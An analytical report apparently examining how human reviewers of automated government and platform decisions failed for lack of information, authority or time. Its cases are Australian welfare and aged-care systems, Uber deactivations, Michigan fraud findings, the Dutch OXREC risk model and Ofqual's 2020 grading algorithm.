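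The subtitle of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes the fault as "when the law is changed but the system isn't". The employment department (DEWR) accepted all the recommendations, according to its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025). Some of the 964 people whose payments were cancelled might have lost them anyway, since an official could have considered their circumstances and still decided to cancel. But they were entitled to that consideration, and a lawyer reading only the statute would have assumed they received it.

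### The Uber drivers

Four drivers lost their Uber accounts after the company accused them of fraud. Uber argued that people had reviewed the cases. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected this "human in the loop" defence in April 2023 because the reviews were only symbolic. The court therefore treated the dismissals as automated decisions under the GDPR.

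The drivers couldn't see what the reviewers had done. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that nobody had contacted them personally about the accusation, although they stood to lose much of their income. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* notes that Uber had also told them the decision was final. A reviewer who never hears the accused person's side has little to check the software's output against.

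The court also held that Uber could not use trade secrecy to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. It ruled eight months before the SCHUFA ruling. Unlike SCHUFA, Uber ran both the software and the review.

### Reviewers who lacked information: Michigan's staff

Staff had some involvement in Michigan's other 28,000 accusations, and many of those were wrong too. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* that, of the first 14,454 it had rechecked, it upheld 7,582 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. The first two columns of the table come from its statement.

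| Reason for reversing the accusation | Share of reversals | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% | Asking the employer for weekly wages |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | Contacting the claimant earlier |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Waiting for it, or reopening the case |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | Checking the file |
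| The appeals body sent the case back | 0.5% | Depends on the case |

Averaging is a fixed rule that predictably produces false accusations. Suppose a cook earns $5,200 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, the wages come to $400 a week, so the cook seems to have worked during every week of the claim. The arithmetic is correct, so an employee who checks only that will miss the mistake.

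On a rough reading of the table, only about one reversal in 20 concerned a mistake clearly visible in the file. Telling staff to read the same files more carefully would therefore have prevented few of the other mistakes, because catching those required weekly wage records or a conversation with the claimant. A sharp employee might have noticed that an average can't show when somebody worked, but averaging was the agency's normal practice, and objecting to it would have meant objecting to thousands of cases at once.

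The agency had a partial defence, because the US Department of Labor disallowed the averaging only afterwards. A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was honest, since the agency dropped these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers were slow to help. The 47.5 per cent is better read as the share of accusations the agency couldn't support.

### Reviewers who lacked information: Dutch probation officers

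The most detailed official findings about reviewers themselves come from the Netherlands, where three probation organisations advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and offenders. Since 2018 their officers have used OXREC, a regression model developed at Oxford University. It uses 13 facts about a person, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate the probability that they will reoffend within two years. For reoffending in general, a probability between 30 and 50 per cent counts as medium risk.

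In a 2025 investigation, reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie JenV) found that the probation service had never run the model correctly. Its software had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for everyone else, and used the wrong weight for drug problems. The software also scored everyone as having no severe mental illness, so people who had one got scores that were too low.

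Another error came from an attempt to avoid bias. The original model included a question about migration background, which the service removed because it would have discriminated directly. In its place, the service gave everybody 30.75 per cent of the weight for a migration background, the share of people with that background among the Swedish prisoners whose data had been used to build the model. The service should have refitted the model without the question, because each weight depends on the others.

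The inspectorate estimates that these faults put the general risk in the wrong category about 21 per cent of the time, too low in 14 per cent and too high in 7. The figure for violent reoffending was 6 per cent. A category counts as wrong here if it differs from the one the model would have given had the service used it as intended, regardless of the person's later behaviour. The estimates come from a simulation of all possible combinations of answers. Some combinations are surely much more common than others, so the share of real people in the wrong category could be higher or lower.

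Officers used OXREC more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and nobody noticed the faults until the inspectorate looked at the code. It would be unfair to blame the officers, because when the model underestimated general risk, it did so by about five percentage points on average, and a score of 34 per cent looks as plausible as one of 39. Allegheny's hotline staff caught some wrong scores, but those errors were much larger. The developers had published OXREC's weights, but the officers' software didn't show them. Someone running a few sample cases through the published formula before the launch could have found the swap in an afternoon.

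It was also hard for the officers to notice when a score didn't suit a particular person. They gathered information about work, housing and attitudes, then filled in OXREC. They saw its result just before they had to enter their final judgement. The inspectorate saw a risk of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The result also went into the report automatically, and officers had to give reasons if they disagreed with it.

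Training material told officers that OXREC only supported their judgement and that they could depart from it. But a training podcast compared the reliability of their own judgement to tossing a coin. It also said that when OXREC gave a low risk and the officer thought it was medium, the officer could check whether the score was only a point or two below medium and adjust their own view accordingly. OXREC was hardly accurate enough to justify such deference. In a Dutch test it scored 0.68 for accuracy, about the same as the American pretrial tools.

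Five officers spoke to the inspectorate, too few to show how common their attitudes are. Some said that OXREC counted as much as their own estimate, that it saved them thinking and writing, and that it could settle doubtful cases. Others said they still had to justify their estimate in full and could certainly disagree with it.

Across all cases, the officers' judgement matched OXREC's 78 per cent of the time. The inspectorate accepts that this figure doesn't show what the officers would have concluded without OXREC. Nobody has checked whether the 22 per cent of disagreements were the same cases as the 21 per cent of wrong categories, so it is not known whether the officers were catching the errors.

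The officers also use three simpler tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. People devised their scoring rules, and officers can see how many points each answer adds. Officers agreed with these tools 82 per cent of the time, slightly more than with OXREC. The tools and cases differ too much for a fair comparison, but officers did not reject the results more often when they could see the points.

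The category "high" also covered different probabilities in different tools. It starts at 19.6 per cent in one of the sexual-offence tools, but at 50 per cent for general reoffending in OXREC. The cut-offs needn't match, because the tools predict different crimes. But the software showed only the category for the sexual-offence tools, not the probability, so an officer who also uses OXREC could easily misread one of the ratings.

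### The dispute over bias in OXREC

In 2020 the Dutch professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OXREC might lead to ethnic profiling because it used a score for the person's neighbourhood. The probation service replied that the model contained no ethnic variables. The minister responsible said the neighbourhood score reflected social and economic status. Neither explained why the score couldn't also act as a proxy for ethnicity.

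The service also argued that the neighbourhood score changed the predicted probability by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. Inspectie JenV saw this small effect as a reason not to use the score, because the standards of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights allow an organisation to use a likely proxy for race only under strict conditions, one of which is that it makes the predictions substantially better. The inspectorate concluded that using the neighbourhood score and income in this way was prohibited, though it did not measure whether people with a migration background received worse advice.

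Officers could do little about this. An officer who suspected that a poor neighbourhood had raised somebody's score couldn't see by how much, and nobody had told officers which people the model was less reliable for, so they could only guess how to correct for the bias.

The service's defence of using a model at all is more convincing. It wanted officers to rely less on gut feeling, and because they rarely learn whether somebody reoffends, it saw OXREC as a substitute for feedback. That aim is reasonable, but a faulty model can't provide reliable feedback. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid told parliament in February 2026 that the service had paused OXREC and intended to use it again once it was repaired, because responsible use makes the advice more efficient and consistent.

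No one knows how much harm the faults did. The inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mentioned OXREC, but did not examine whether a correct score would have changed the advice or the sentence.

### Reviewers who lacked authority

Australia's aged care assessors may know that a result is wrong but be unable to change it. An assessor visits or telephones an older person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which then sets the level of government-funded care. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so it is not a learned model. Lauren Liao reports in the Aged Care Guide that early official guidance promised assessors an override, but that the department removed it before the tool went live.

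Officials called assessment delegates formally decide each person's classification, but they must use the methods that the rules prescribe, according to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). A delegate who has to accept the tool's answer only adds a signature. In The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a senator asks the department what the assessors are for if they can't override the tool, and the inquiry hears that they are there to run it.

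The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The Ombudsman also called the tool a "technological black box". The public had too little information to see how answers became results, even though fixed rules are easy to explain in principle. The department had published details of the funding algorithm earlier that month, though it was unclear whether outside experts could reproduce the results from them.

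The department replied that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently. It also cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman objected that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and the law.

Consistency is a serious argument against letting assessors override the tool. Most of the 62 American bail judges made predictions worse when they overrode an algorithm, and assessors might give more care to people who plead well. The Ombudsman did not test the accuracy of the tool's clinical results or count the wrong ones, so the investigation can't show that assessors would have done better. It does show that assessors can't correct a clear mistake when they recognise one, which is a problem however rare such mistakes are.

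The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department has also attributed inappropriate results to the assessors who enter the answers. Bad answers may well explain some of these results, but blaming assessors is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, because they take the blame for an outcome they aren't allowed to change. It also gives them a reason to adjust the answers until the result looks right, as some pretrial officers did in Virginia.

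*Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called in November 2026 for immediate changes to the law so that assessors can override the tool. The government plans a narrower change, a review route for exceptional circumstances, from January 2027. Whether this helps will depend partly on whose circumstances count as exceptional.

Expert advisers can lack authority as well. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, though the lower grades weren't necessarily wrong. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

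### Reviewers who lacked time

None of these investigations identified lack of time as the main problem, perhaps because it is harder to prove. An inspector can check the rules to see which powers reviewers lacked, and the screen to see which information was missing. Proving that reviewers were rushed requires comparing the time they spent with the time the files needed. Some of the best evidence comes from researchers, such as those who found defective requests that the hurried Los Angeles court had let through. In Poland's job centres, overwork was one of several problems, so its effect is impossible to separate from theirs.

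Requiring human review can easily leave reviewers with too little time for each case. Since August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency has allowed only trained staff to decide that somebody committed fraud. In the 22 months before that, it made about 50,000 fraud findings with the computer's help, or about 2,300 a month. If a proper review takes two hours, including calls to the claimant and the employer, the same caseload would need about 30 full-time employees. Ten employees would have only 40 minutes per case and would probably skip the calls first.
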